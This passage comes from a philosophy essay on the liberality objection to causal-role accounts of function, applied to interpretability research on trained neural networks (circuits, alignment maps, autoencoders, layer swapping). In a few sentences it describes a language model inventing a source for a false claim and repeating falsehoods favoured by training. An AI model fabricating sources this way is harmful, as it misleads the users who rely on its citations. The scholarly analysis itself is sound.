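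Universal disease poses a different problem for Boorse and Piccinini. As Neander pointed out, if a disease spread through the whole population, the damaged organs would no longer make their contribution regularly, so on their accounts the organs would lose their function and nothing would be wrong with them. Even healthy eyes would lose their function if a pandemic damaged people's bodies so badly that seeing no longer helped anyone survive.

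We could avoid this result by counting earlier generations when we decide what is normal, but functions would then depend on history, which these accounts were supposed to do without. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* (2019; online 2022) that the main rivals of selected-effect accounts all rely on history somewhere. He thinks Boorse needs it to say what is typical, Bigelow and Pargetter need it to say which habitat is natural, and Cummins's followers need it to make sense of malfunction. At least one philosopher has since replied that Garson misinterprets the accounts he criticises. Even if Garson is right, relying on past statistics differs from relying on past selection, because a biologist can know what hearts have usually done without knowing why they evolved.

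### Keeping oneself going

Mossio and colleagues define functions by self-maintenance. They introduce the idea with physical systems that help to sustain themselves, such as a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises the wax, and creates a current that brings in oxygen and removes waste gases. Burning produces the flame, which maintains the conditions for burning, and they call this circular dependence "closure". A system with closure must do certain things to keep existing, so they think it has goals that no observer chose for it.

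In their view the parts of a flame still have no functions, because they all combine to produce a single pattern, and so contribute in only one way. An organism produces many distinct structures that contribute in different ways. A trait T therefore has a function in a self-maintaining system S if and only if:

1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S;
2. the organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T;
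3. S is organisationally differentiated, which means that it produces distinct structures, each with its own contribution.

The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping helps maintain the body, the body maintains the heart, and the body also produces other parts, such as the lungs and kidneys. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, because the animal doesn't produce the oxygen it breathes, so it is useful but has no function.

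This account revives the idea that a part's function explains why the part is there. If a heart had not been pumping for the past hour, there would be no living heart now. Cummins's argument against this idea was about how organisms come to have their parts, so it mostly doesn't apply to an explanation of how a part continues to exist.

The heart's noise fails the first condition in an animal that no doctor examines. Mossio and colleagues allow that the noise might have a secondary function in people. They distinguish several "regimes" of self-maintenance, which are different ways that members of the same class of systems can keep themselves going. A part's primary function is its contribution to the most basic regime, and its secondary functions are its contributions to more complex ones. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and holding up glasses may be a secondary function.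 The heart's primary function is to pump, but making noise may be a secondary function in a regime that includes medicine.

This ranking would satisfy many critics of Cummins, but Mossio and colleagues admit that which regime is basic depends on the context in which we define the class of systems. They also say that it doesn't matter how often a part makes its contribution. Rita Marley's dreadlocks therefore seem to have a function after all, because her body produced them and they helped to keep it in existence.

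Reproduction causes the opposite problem, because an animal's sex organs don't maintain the animal, and in the salmon they destroy it. Mossio and colleagues accept that such organs have no function for the individual, but suggest that they may have one in a larger self-maintaining system made up of successive generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno 2011) takes up these cases. The suggestion fits reproduction well, but it means the self-maintaining system need not be an individual organism.

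### Garson's gas leak and panic attacks

Garson argues that defining functions by self-maintenance counts too many effects as functions, as Cummins's definition does. Rider describes this argument and replies to it in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*. On Garson's simplified version of the organisational account, a trait's function is an effect that helps the trait to persist within a generation or multiply across generations. He gives two counterexamples, in which something has such an effect but the effect is not its function. In the first, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak, so the leak helps to preserve itself. In the second, each attack of a person's panic disorder leaves the person more nervous, which makes another attack more likely, so the disorder maintains itself.

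The full definition excludes the gas leak, because a leak doesn't produce differentiated parts that maintain one another. The panic disorder is a better counterexample because it occurs in an organism, whose parts do maintain one another. Rider replies that the disorder is only a cycle, like Mossio and Moreno's example of billiard balls that bounce off one another forever on a frictionless table. The balls' motion sustains itself but doesn't produce or maintain the balls, and the panic attacks reinforce one another without producing the nerves and glands involved. Rider adds that an organism has processes that regulate other processes. If the senses and nervous system signal danger where there is none, they are failing to regulate the heart and glands properly, so the disorder is a malfunction.

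This reply shows that the disorder isn't a self-maintaining system in its own right, but it's less clear that the panic attacks have no function in the person's life. Mossio and colleagues say that eyes have a function even though blind people survive, because someone who loses her sight has to shift to a new regime and find other ways of getting food and moving around. Someone who recovers from a long panic disorder may also have to reorganise her life. To treat the two cases differently, Mossio and colleagues need to say that sight helps to maintain a person while panic only changes how she maintains herself. That seems true, but showing it requires a measure of how well different regimes keep people alive, which the three conditions don't provide.

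Rider also relies on a rule from Montévil and Mossio that no subsystem of a larger closed system can realise closure. If an organism realises closure, neither its panic attacks nor its tumours can do so. But the rule could also exclude organisms, because every animal belongs to an ecosystem, and Mossio and Bich (2017) concede in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that ecosystems might realise closure. Montévil and Mossio say that systems can have a *tendency* to closure, in varying degrees, and other researchers have used this idea to assign functions to organisms in ecosystems. However, if a degree of closure is enough for functions, we can no longer exclude a tumour just because it's part of a body.

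Rider thinks the theory doesn't need to survive every counterexample, because it is best understood as a framework for building models, and any general model leaves out details that would exclude odd cases. He follows the biologist Richard Levins, who argued that a model can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Researchers have used the framework to model how breast tissue forms in cell culture, adding and removing constraints to find out what each one does.

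The liberality objection is about which effects are functions. A model that isn't meant to settle this question can still be useful, but it isn't an alternative to Cummins's account. Montévil and Mossio also say that providing a model of closure is not their purpose, so Rider is reinterpreting their theory rather than reporting it.

### Adding ancestry to the analysis

Another proposal keeps functional analysis but uses a part's history to limit the functions that an analysis can assign to it. Ron McClamrock's *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the main purpose of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do. It adds that F is a function of a structure S only if S's performing F is part of the causal explanation of S's ability to perform F. S is a type of structure, such as the heart, so the performances that help explain a heart's ability can be those of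 earlier hearts.

Today's hearts can pump partly because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners to leave descendants. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping did not help to give today's hearts the ability to thump, so the constraint excludes the noise even if doctors now find it useful. The constraint also gives the right result for the wings of pigeons, which can fly partly because their ancestors flew, and for adrenalin, since obesity probably killed few of our ancestors.

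McClamrock applies the same constraint to artifacts, with people's intentions in place of natural selection. Cummins had mentioned a rock with a hollow that was made by a glacier and holds holy water. McClamrock answers that the hollow's function explains why the rock has its place in the ritual, though not why the hollow has its shape. Similarly, the function of an adjustment screw explains why a car has one, even if another company chose the number of threads.

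Griffiths made a similar proposal in 1993. He takes the target capacity to be the fitness of a trait's past owners, meaning their capacity to survive and reproduce, and counts the trait's contributions to it as its proper functions. For Walsh and Ariew, a trait has a function relative to either past or present conditions of selection if it contributes significantly to its owners' average fitness under those conditions. The heart's noise then has no function relative to our distant ancestors, though it may have one relative to a population with stethoscopes.

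These proposals require historical evidence, but anatomists often can't tell what selection favoured a muscle for, and Piccinini thinks the history is typically unknown, and perhaps unknowable, in cognitive neuroscience. Hundertmark and colleagues try to reduce the need for such evidence. On their "blueprint" account, a part's function is whatever it would contribute to the system's capacities if the system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what "fully functional" and "natural" mean, but the part itself need not have a history of selection. Anatomists could therefore study a healthy animal without tracing the history of each muscle. However, this definition doesn't restrict which of the system's capacities count. A fully functional circulatory system in its natural environment makes a noise, so making noise would be one of the heart's blueprint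 functions.

### Can a causal-role account allow malfunction?

Unlike selected-effect accounts, McClamrock's constraint doesn't obviously allow for malfunction. It requires a structure to be able to perform its function, and a heart that can't pump seems to lack that ability. Cummins's first condition raises the same difficulty. Davies accepts this consequence and denies that natural parts malfunction.

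In 2023 a defender of causal roles argued that this difficulty rests on an ambiguity. "Can pump" is incomplete until we say under what conditions. Suppose a rocket's tank is empty. If an engineer asks whether the rocket can launch, we may say that it can, once someone fills the tank and presses the button. If a villain is about to press the button, we say that it can't. Both answers are correct, because the first assumes that someone will add fuel and the second requires the fuel to be there already.

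In the 2023 argument, a capacity has triggering conditions, *T*, which set it off, and basis conditions, *B*, which must already hold for a thing to have the capacity. Two capacities are equivalent if they lead to the same result and have the same combined set of conditions, *T* ∪ *B*. For example, a healthy heart pumps efficiently when blood and electrical signals arrive, and one of its basis conditions is that its muscle is strong enough for the blood pressure. A failing heart would also pump efficiently if blood and signals arrived and its muscle were strong enough. For the failing heart, sufficient muscle strength is a triggering condition instead of a basis condition, so the two hearts have different but equivalent capacities.

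The same analysis of circulation then applies to both patients. If medicine restored the failing heart's strength, the heart would pump efficiently and the body would receive enough oxygen. The failing heart therefore has the function of pumping efficiently. It malfunctions because its capacity to do so needs more triggering conditions than some standard capacity does.

This is a good answer to the charge that a causal-role account of malfunction contradicts itself, but it doesn't settle which capacity is the standard. The 2023 argument leaves that open, with statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and people's attitudes as possible sources. We also need a reason not to count chambers, valves and muscle among a pebble's triggering conditions, since a pebble would pump if it had them.

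Choosing the conditions well can solve another problem that Piccinini credits to Elselijn Kingma. A stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. Neither stomach is contributing to its owner's goals, but only the poisoned one malfunctions. Under the 2023 argument, the absence of hard exercise would be one of the triggering conditions for digestion. Piccinini's own solution explains why it should be one, since the runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently, while the poison involves no such trade-off.

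None of this makes Cummins's account less liberal. If making rain is a function of clouds, a cloud that passes over a field without raining might be malfunctioning. In the 2023 argument, Cummins's definition is only a necessary condition, and we can add a restriction such as ancestry. A failing heart could then satisfy McClamrock's constraint after all, because it can pump efficiently given enough strength, and the pumping of earlier hearts helps to explain why it has that capacity.

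### Results and costs

| What fixes the target capacity | Heart's noise | Clouds making rain | Causing disease | A capacity chosen at will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organism's goals | Excluded, unless diagnosis counts | Excluded, if only organisms' goals count | Excluded | Excluded |
| A propensity to survive | Included if unusual situations count | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
| Self-maintenance | Possible secondary function | Excluded, unless the system is an ecosystem | Disputed | Excluded within a given system |
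| Ancestry | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, except where selection favoured it | Excluded within a given lineage |

All four proposals handle clouds better than Cummins's measures do. Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, though they regard the simpler cases as controversial. The main exception is an ecosystem in which rain keeps a forest alive and the forest returns water to the air, where it forms more clouds. If the forest and its weather make up one self-maintaining system, the clouds nearly meet all three conditions.

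Under these restrictions, an earth scientist couldn't assign functions to the parts of the carbon cycle, and a neurologist couldn't say that a receptor has a function in causing paralysis. They could still give the same explanations using words such as "role" or "effect", so the loss is small if "function" implies a purpose and larger if it's the usual term for a part's place in an analysis. Requiring self-maintenance also excludes radios, which is a more serious problem because their parts clearly have functions. Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work. Piccinini's account covers them, and McClamrock's does so by appealing to people's intentions.

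The proposals also leave us some freedom to choose the containing system. Once we choose an animal, its survival or ancestry greatly limits which capacities we can use to assign functions. But we could choose a tumour instead. If selection among its cells favoured a protein because it resisted treatment, an oncologist could use McClamrock's constraint to say that the protein's function is to resist treatment.

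## How does the objection arise for trained neural networks?

Researchers who study neural networks often explain what a network can do by citing what its parts do, much as physiologists explain circulation. For instance, they say that one part detects a repeated word and another copies a name. They have more freedom than physiologists to choose what to explain, because they can read and change every number in a network and test almost any behaviour.

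### Networks, heads and circuits

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons form layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The weights start out random. During training, another program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

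A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Most language models, including GPT-2, are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each word and add to these lists at every layer. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to later ones, while a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP, works on each word separately. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the result of all this work as a sum:

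final list = starting list + contributions of all the heads + contributions of all the MLPs

The components still affect one another, because what each one contributes depends on what earlier ones have added.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, removing or overwriting a component's output to see what changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two standard tests. Removing the circuit should make the network worse at the behaviour, and the circuit should produce the behaviour by itself.

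The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found this circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the heads as falling into seven functional classes. Roughly, some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) adds that the circuit stops working when the sentence is reworded slightly.

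This explanation fits Cummins's definition well. The containing system is GPT-2, the target capacity is completing these sentences correctly, and one attention head can copy a name. The account of the circuit explains the target capacity partly by citing this copying, so relative to that account, the head's function is to copy the name. Someone who calls it "the part that copies the name" doesn't have to claim anything about why the head is there or whether the copying benefits anyone.

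However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that neurons and attention heads often don't match functional roles cleanly, so researchers look for other ways to divide the network. Finding circuits is also only one way to analyze a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that some researchers in the 1990s instead sorted a network's internal activity into a few states and described how the network moved between them. Franklin-Hall's problem of how to divide a neuron therefore arises for trained networks too.

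### A part that adds a constant

A tiny network shows how a part's function depends on the choice of target capacity. Suppose its output is *y* = *a* + *b*. Part *a* copies the input, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and part *b* always contributes 0.1.

| Input | *a* | *b* | Output | Output without *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

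Whether *b* has a function depends on what we want to explain, even though the network stays the same. If we want to explain how the network ranks its inputs, *b* has no function, because the network gives 1 a higher output than 0 with or without it. If we want to explain how the network produces a mean output of 0.6, *b* does have a function, because removing it lowers the mean to 0.5.

The second analysis would score very low on Cummins's measures, since *b* adds to the mean much as the heart adds to an animal's weight. But a researcher who ablates *b* and looks only at the mean will find a clear effect, and the result won't show that the mean was not worth explaining. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses how, in real networks, how important a circuit seems also depends on the score researchers choose and on what they put in place of the missing parts.

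### The four test cases in a network

Each of the critics' four kinds of example has a counterpart in a network.

| Test case | Example from biology or geology | Example from a network |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental effect | The heart makes a noise. | Part *b* gives the output a mean of 0.6. |
| A system with no purpose | Clouds make rain. | Part of an untrained network responds to a certain word. |
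| A harmful capacity | Disrupted receptors cause paralysis. | A head helps a language model to invent a source for a false claim. |
| A capacity chosen at will | Any capacity will do. | A head makes "Tuesday" slightly more likely after a comma. |

Neither a trained network nor a cloud is alive, so we can't use that test to distinguish them. An untrained network is a closer match for the cloud. It has the same layers and heads as a trained one and turns text into predictions, but its weights are random. Although its designers intended the heads to move information between words, nobody intended a particular head to copy names, and no training has shaped it to do so.

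The comparison with disease is also imperfect, because a disease harms the organism that has it, whereas a model that invents a source harms its users. Training may even have favoured the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat a common falsehood because doing so reduced its error during training.

The objection arises most easily for an arbitrarily chosen behaviour, because anyone can collect some inputs, choose a score and find out which parts of the network affect it. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that does this for any set of texts. It labels each attention head as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant according to its effect on how well the model performs the task, so the same head can have different labels for different tasks. Like Cummins's functions, these labels are relative to a target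 capacity.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds a related difficulty with circuits built from whole components. The circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, mostly because they share the same MLPs. An MLP described as "the part that does F" may equally be the part that does G and H. Circuits built from individual neurons are more specific to a task, but they vary more between examples of the same task.

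### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Network researchers have found that several competing explanations can pass their usual tests even when nobody disputes which capacity is being explained. The problem therefore isn't limited to examples that might seem contrived, such as those above or the philosophers' examples about hearts and clouds.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had only two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

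They then asked what the neurons in each circuit were doing, allowing only logical operations such as AND and OR as answers. There can be several answers for the same neuron. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of its two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. An interpretation of a whole circuit must also account for how each neuron's value follows from the earlier ones, but many interpretations passed this test. The perfect circuits had an average of about 536 each, or more than 45,000 in all.

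Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". They tested two algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 ways to match their steps perfectly to groups of neurons.

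The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

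Several explanations can be compatible if they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they answer the same question by the same method, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, since Méloux and colleagues see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

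This result means that, on Cummins's account, specifying the system and the target capacity may not determine the functions of the system's parts. The same neuron could have the function of computing OR relative to one analysis and AND relative to another. Both descriptions of the summing neuron are accurate, because its activation distinguishes the inputs in both ways.

The 85 circuits are weaker evidence. Cummins points out that something may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Similarly, a circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be what the intact network relies on. Cummins's second condition requires an explanation of the whole system's capacity, and a circuit's success in isolation doesn't provide one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard along these lines that would require researchers to give a causal reason for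 leaving a component out.

### Do language models have the same problem?

Méloux and colleagues admit that their small networks differ greatly from language models. Several papers from 2026 look for the same problem in larger models.

Chen and colleagues returned to the task about John and Mary in GPT-2. They used an automatic search to find a set of connections that could do the task by itself, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the total. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, which is 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either set and close to what chance would produce. The researchers eventually found 20 such sets, including one with only three connections. None of those three was indispensable, because the search could find other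 good sets without it.

They conclude that a circuit is one of many working versions of a mechanism, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism. They think these versions coexist during normal operation, unlike in self-repair, where backup components take over after damage.

Another of their results makes this harder to interpret. When they removed either set and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only about 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two names. But removing one set left more than nine-tenths of the other, which works perfectly by itself. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model interferes. If the rest interferes, the search may have assembled a set of connections that can do the task but does not do it in the intact model.

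*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds that different circuits can work equally well, in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but interprets them as different parts carrying out one mechanism. It compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. On this view, the functions can be settled even if the parts that perform them are not. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

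Alternatives may be more common for some questions than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three families of language models on questions in ordinary language. For each answer, it takes the group of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible and tries every smaller group within it. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

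*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail we choose to include. At one extreme, a circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. This is a good reason to accept several descriptions at different levels of detail, but it doesn't explain the cases in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, where the competing algorithms are at the same level.

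### Can an untrained network match an algorithm?

To look for an algorithm inside a network, researchers match the algorithm's steps to the network's activations and test the match by swapping values. Suppose an algorithm for the John and Mary task first records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then chooses the other person. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second person, so the algorithm answers "Juana". If we replace the recorded value with one from a sentence where the first person is the giver, the algorithm answers "Kristi". We make the corresponding swap inside the network, using activations from the other sentence. If the network also changes its answer to "Kristi", the match passes this test. A match's score is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

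A value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map. The map converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which supposedly hold the value, and can convert them back after the swap. Researchers train the map to maximize the score. Most allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, but the theory behind the method doesn't require the map to be linear.

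Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test becomes trivial. Given five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that does a task and any algorithm for that task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every output is obtainable from some activations of each layer.
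4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, if a layer's activations still reveal which input the network received, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in a swap and produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network.

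The proof doesn't cover untrained networks, because they fail the fifth assumption, but the researchers' experiments do. They first used a small network for a task with two pairs of items, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With a complicated map, even an untrained network agreed with an algorithm after more than 80 per cent of the swaps. They then tested Pythia language models on the task about indirect objects. Models with random weights, which can't do the task, agreed with an algorithm after 100 per cent of the swaps.

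Two of their findings limit the result. One algorithm for the first task never scored much above 50 per cent, which they attribute to a map that was still too simple. In the language models, the map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than where the model keeps their order.

Untrained networks pose less of a problem for Cummins's definition than these scores suggest. A random model can't complete the sentences, so it has no such capacity to explain, and none of its parts has a function relative to it. The perfect score comes from the model and the map together, much as detecting heart disease takes a heart, a stethoscope and a doctor. The theorem is more troubling, because it concerns networks that do have the capacity. If every algorithm for a task has a perfect map, a perfect score can't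 show which algorithm's steps the network's parts perform. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise points out that exact agreement after interventions doesn't show where in the network each step takes place.

Allowing only linear maps helps. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them to trust linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally. Some researchers also think networks store certain information in ways a linear map would miss.

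Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them link causally unrelated features of a network and so imitate the value the researcher was looking for. With one kind of map, for example, the gender of a sentence's subject could seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even when a researcher finds such an imitation, the network may still store the real value in a form that the map can't read.

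### Readable features in random networks

Another popular method is to search for meaningful parts without starting from an algorithm. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions economic development. There are far too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each one. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

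In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each word. They scored a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder.

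In the larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, while the control did little better than chance. In the smallest models, training made more of a difference. One explanation is that any particular word appears only occasionally, which gives language a structure that autoencoders can detect, and a random network passes this structure on. Heap and colleagues show in simple simulations that a random network can preserve such structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they don't claim to know which effect explains their results.

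The features themselves differed. A typical feature in an untrained network responded only to the word "trainers". In trained networks, later layers had more features that responded to a range of words, while features in the untrained networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something special in a trained model, but they say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing special there.

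The score also measures only how well a description predicts *when* a feature is active, not what the feature does to the network's output. The feature for "trainers" may satisfy Cummins's first condition, because the network can respond to that word, but the score provides no evidence that this response helps to explain anything the network can do. If researchers assigned functions from the descriptions alone, they would assign them to random networks as readily as to trained ones.

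*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing every explanation against random networks. Researchers would apply the same method to *B* randomised networks and count the number *k* whose explanations fit at least as well as the original one. The probability of so good a fit arising by chance is then estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. A test like this would catch features that don't depend on training. But it wouldn't catch the network's equivalent of heart noise, because training can produce a useless constant such as *b* along with the useful parts.

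## Which of the replies still work for trained networks?

Philosophers who write about neural networks often recommend methods from biology. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that studying a trained network piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole. They want researchers to uncover its functional organisation by coordinating several discovery strategies from the life sciences, because they think safety depends on understanding that organisation. Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, describes such explanations in terms close to Cummins's.

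These recommendations assume that we already know which behaviour to explain. The replies to the liberality objection might help us choose, but much of the evidence for testing them on networks comes from engineers with other aims, such as making models smaller. We therefore have to infer what their experiments imply for the replies by Craver, Davies and the others.

### What do Cummins's measures still exclude?

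A language model scores very high on Cummins's three measures. A neuron only multiplies, adds and applies a simple rule. None of these operations resembles completing a sentence, so the sophistication must come from the way thousands of neurons are organised. But the same operations produce all the model's behaviour, including inventing a source or slightly favouring "Tuesday" after a comma, so nearly everything the model does passes if we analyse it far enough down.

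Cummins's measures do exclude one common kind of explanation. A transformer's final list is a sum of contributions, so researchers can calculate how much each head adds directly to the model's score for a given next word. If the score for "Mary" is 12, one head might add 3, another 2, and so on. This explains a score by smaller scores, just as Cummins's account (10) explained a noise by smaller noises. It is much better to explain that one head detects the repeated name and another suppresses it, since neither job is a smaller version of choosing "Mary". The measures therefore give us a reason to prefer accounts of what heads do to lists of how much they matter. As with heart noise, however, a researcher can usually replace the trivial account with an interesting one, for example by tracing a head's preference for "Tuesday" back through many earlier parts.

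The measure of complexity also gives an odd result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that have few connections because training forces most of their weights to be zero. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The models needed these circuits, since removing one severely impaired performance.

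Most people would say that the smaller circuit gives the better explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress what we observe by exploiting regularities. Cummins's measure favours the explanation that uses the larger circuit, because that explanation attributes a more complex organisation to the model. He could answer that much of the complexity in an ordinary model belongs to other tasks that use the same connections. But he would then need a rule for separating the organisation specific to one capacity from the rest, and he lacked such a rule in the case of heart noise too.

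### Is a network more than the sum of its layers?

Craver requires a mechanism whose parts depend on their arrangement in space and time. In a network, the order of the layers corresponds to timing and the connections to place. A head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 5 has added to the list, but not the other way round. Engineers have also rearranged and removed layers, which comes close to running Wimsatt's four tests for an aggregate.

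In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made changes to Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, without retraining it after each one. They tested it on science questions, common sense, word prediction and mathematical problems. The first and last few layers proved essential, so the researchers concentrated on the layers in between.

| Wimsatt's test | What Sun and colleagues did to the middle layers | Result |
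|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts | Ran them in reverse or random order | Performance fell gradually. |
| Substituting one part for another | Replaced them with copies of the central layer | Performance soon fell to the level of guessing. |
| Removing parts | Skipped them | Performance fell gradually. |
| Preventing the parts from interacting | Ran them side by side and averaged their outputs | Performance fell gradually, except on mathematical problems, where it fell steeply. |

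Wimsatt's remaining test is to take the whole apart and put it back together. This is easy to do with a network because we can copy its weights to another computer, but each weight has to go back to its own place in the network, just as each blood vessel has to go back to its own place after heart surgery.

The middle layers behave like an aggregate in some of these tests but not in others. Copies of one layer could not replace the rest, as they could if the layers were interchangeable like spoonfuls of gin. Sun and colleagues conclude that the layers do different things but share a format, so each can still use the list when it arrives from an unexpected layer. A gradual fall in performance is also weaker evidence of an aggregate than it seems, because a benchmark score is the proportion of questions that a model answers correctly, and it can fall smoothly even if the model loses each answer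 all at once.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found a similar tolerance in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) shows that we should separate two kinds of exchange that Wimsatt's first test groups together. We can copy one layer's weights over another's, which erases the second layer, or swap the two layers, so that both still run. Garcia measured how far each change moved a model's predictions, with 0 meaning no change. In GPT-2 Medium, copying between the fifth and sixth layers moved the predictions by only 0.036 on average, but copying between the first and second moved them by 2.60. Of the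 276 pairs of layers, 98 had a value below 0.10. Swapping never did more damage than copying in any pair Garcia tested, and in one larger model, Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave different results for which layers were safe to remove.

Since Wimsatt's tests apply to properties, a model can be highly organised with respect to arithmetic and less so with respect to common-sense questions. On Craver's account, we can then assign functions more confidently when explaining the arithmetic. This seems sensible, and the account still excludes the constant that merely raises a network's mean output. But it doesn't exclude harmful behaviour. A model that invents a convincing source has to produce a suitable author, title and year in the right order, which probably takes as much organisation as citing a real one. An untrained network also has layers in a fixed order, and exchanging two of them changes its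 output.

Craver's account also needed a way to decide which parts belong to a mechanism. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers three statistical tests for circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model does.
- **Independence:** once we remove the circuit, the performance of the remaining parts should be statistically independent of the original model's performance.
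- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no connection that we could remove without significantly changing its performance.

The minimality test can show that a part does *not* belong, which Craver's three experiments could not do. But the tests start from a task τ = (𝒟, *s*), where 𝒟 is a collection of inputs and *s* is a way of scoring the outputs. Whether minimality excludes a useless constant depends on *s*. Since the researcher chooses τ, the tests restrict the parts but not the target capacity.

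### When other parts make up for a loss

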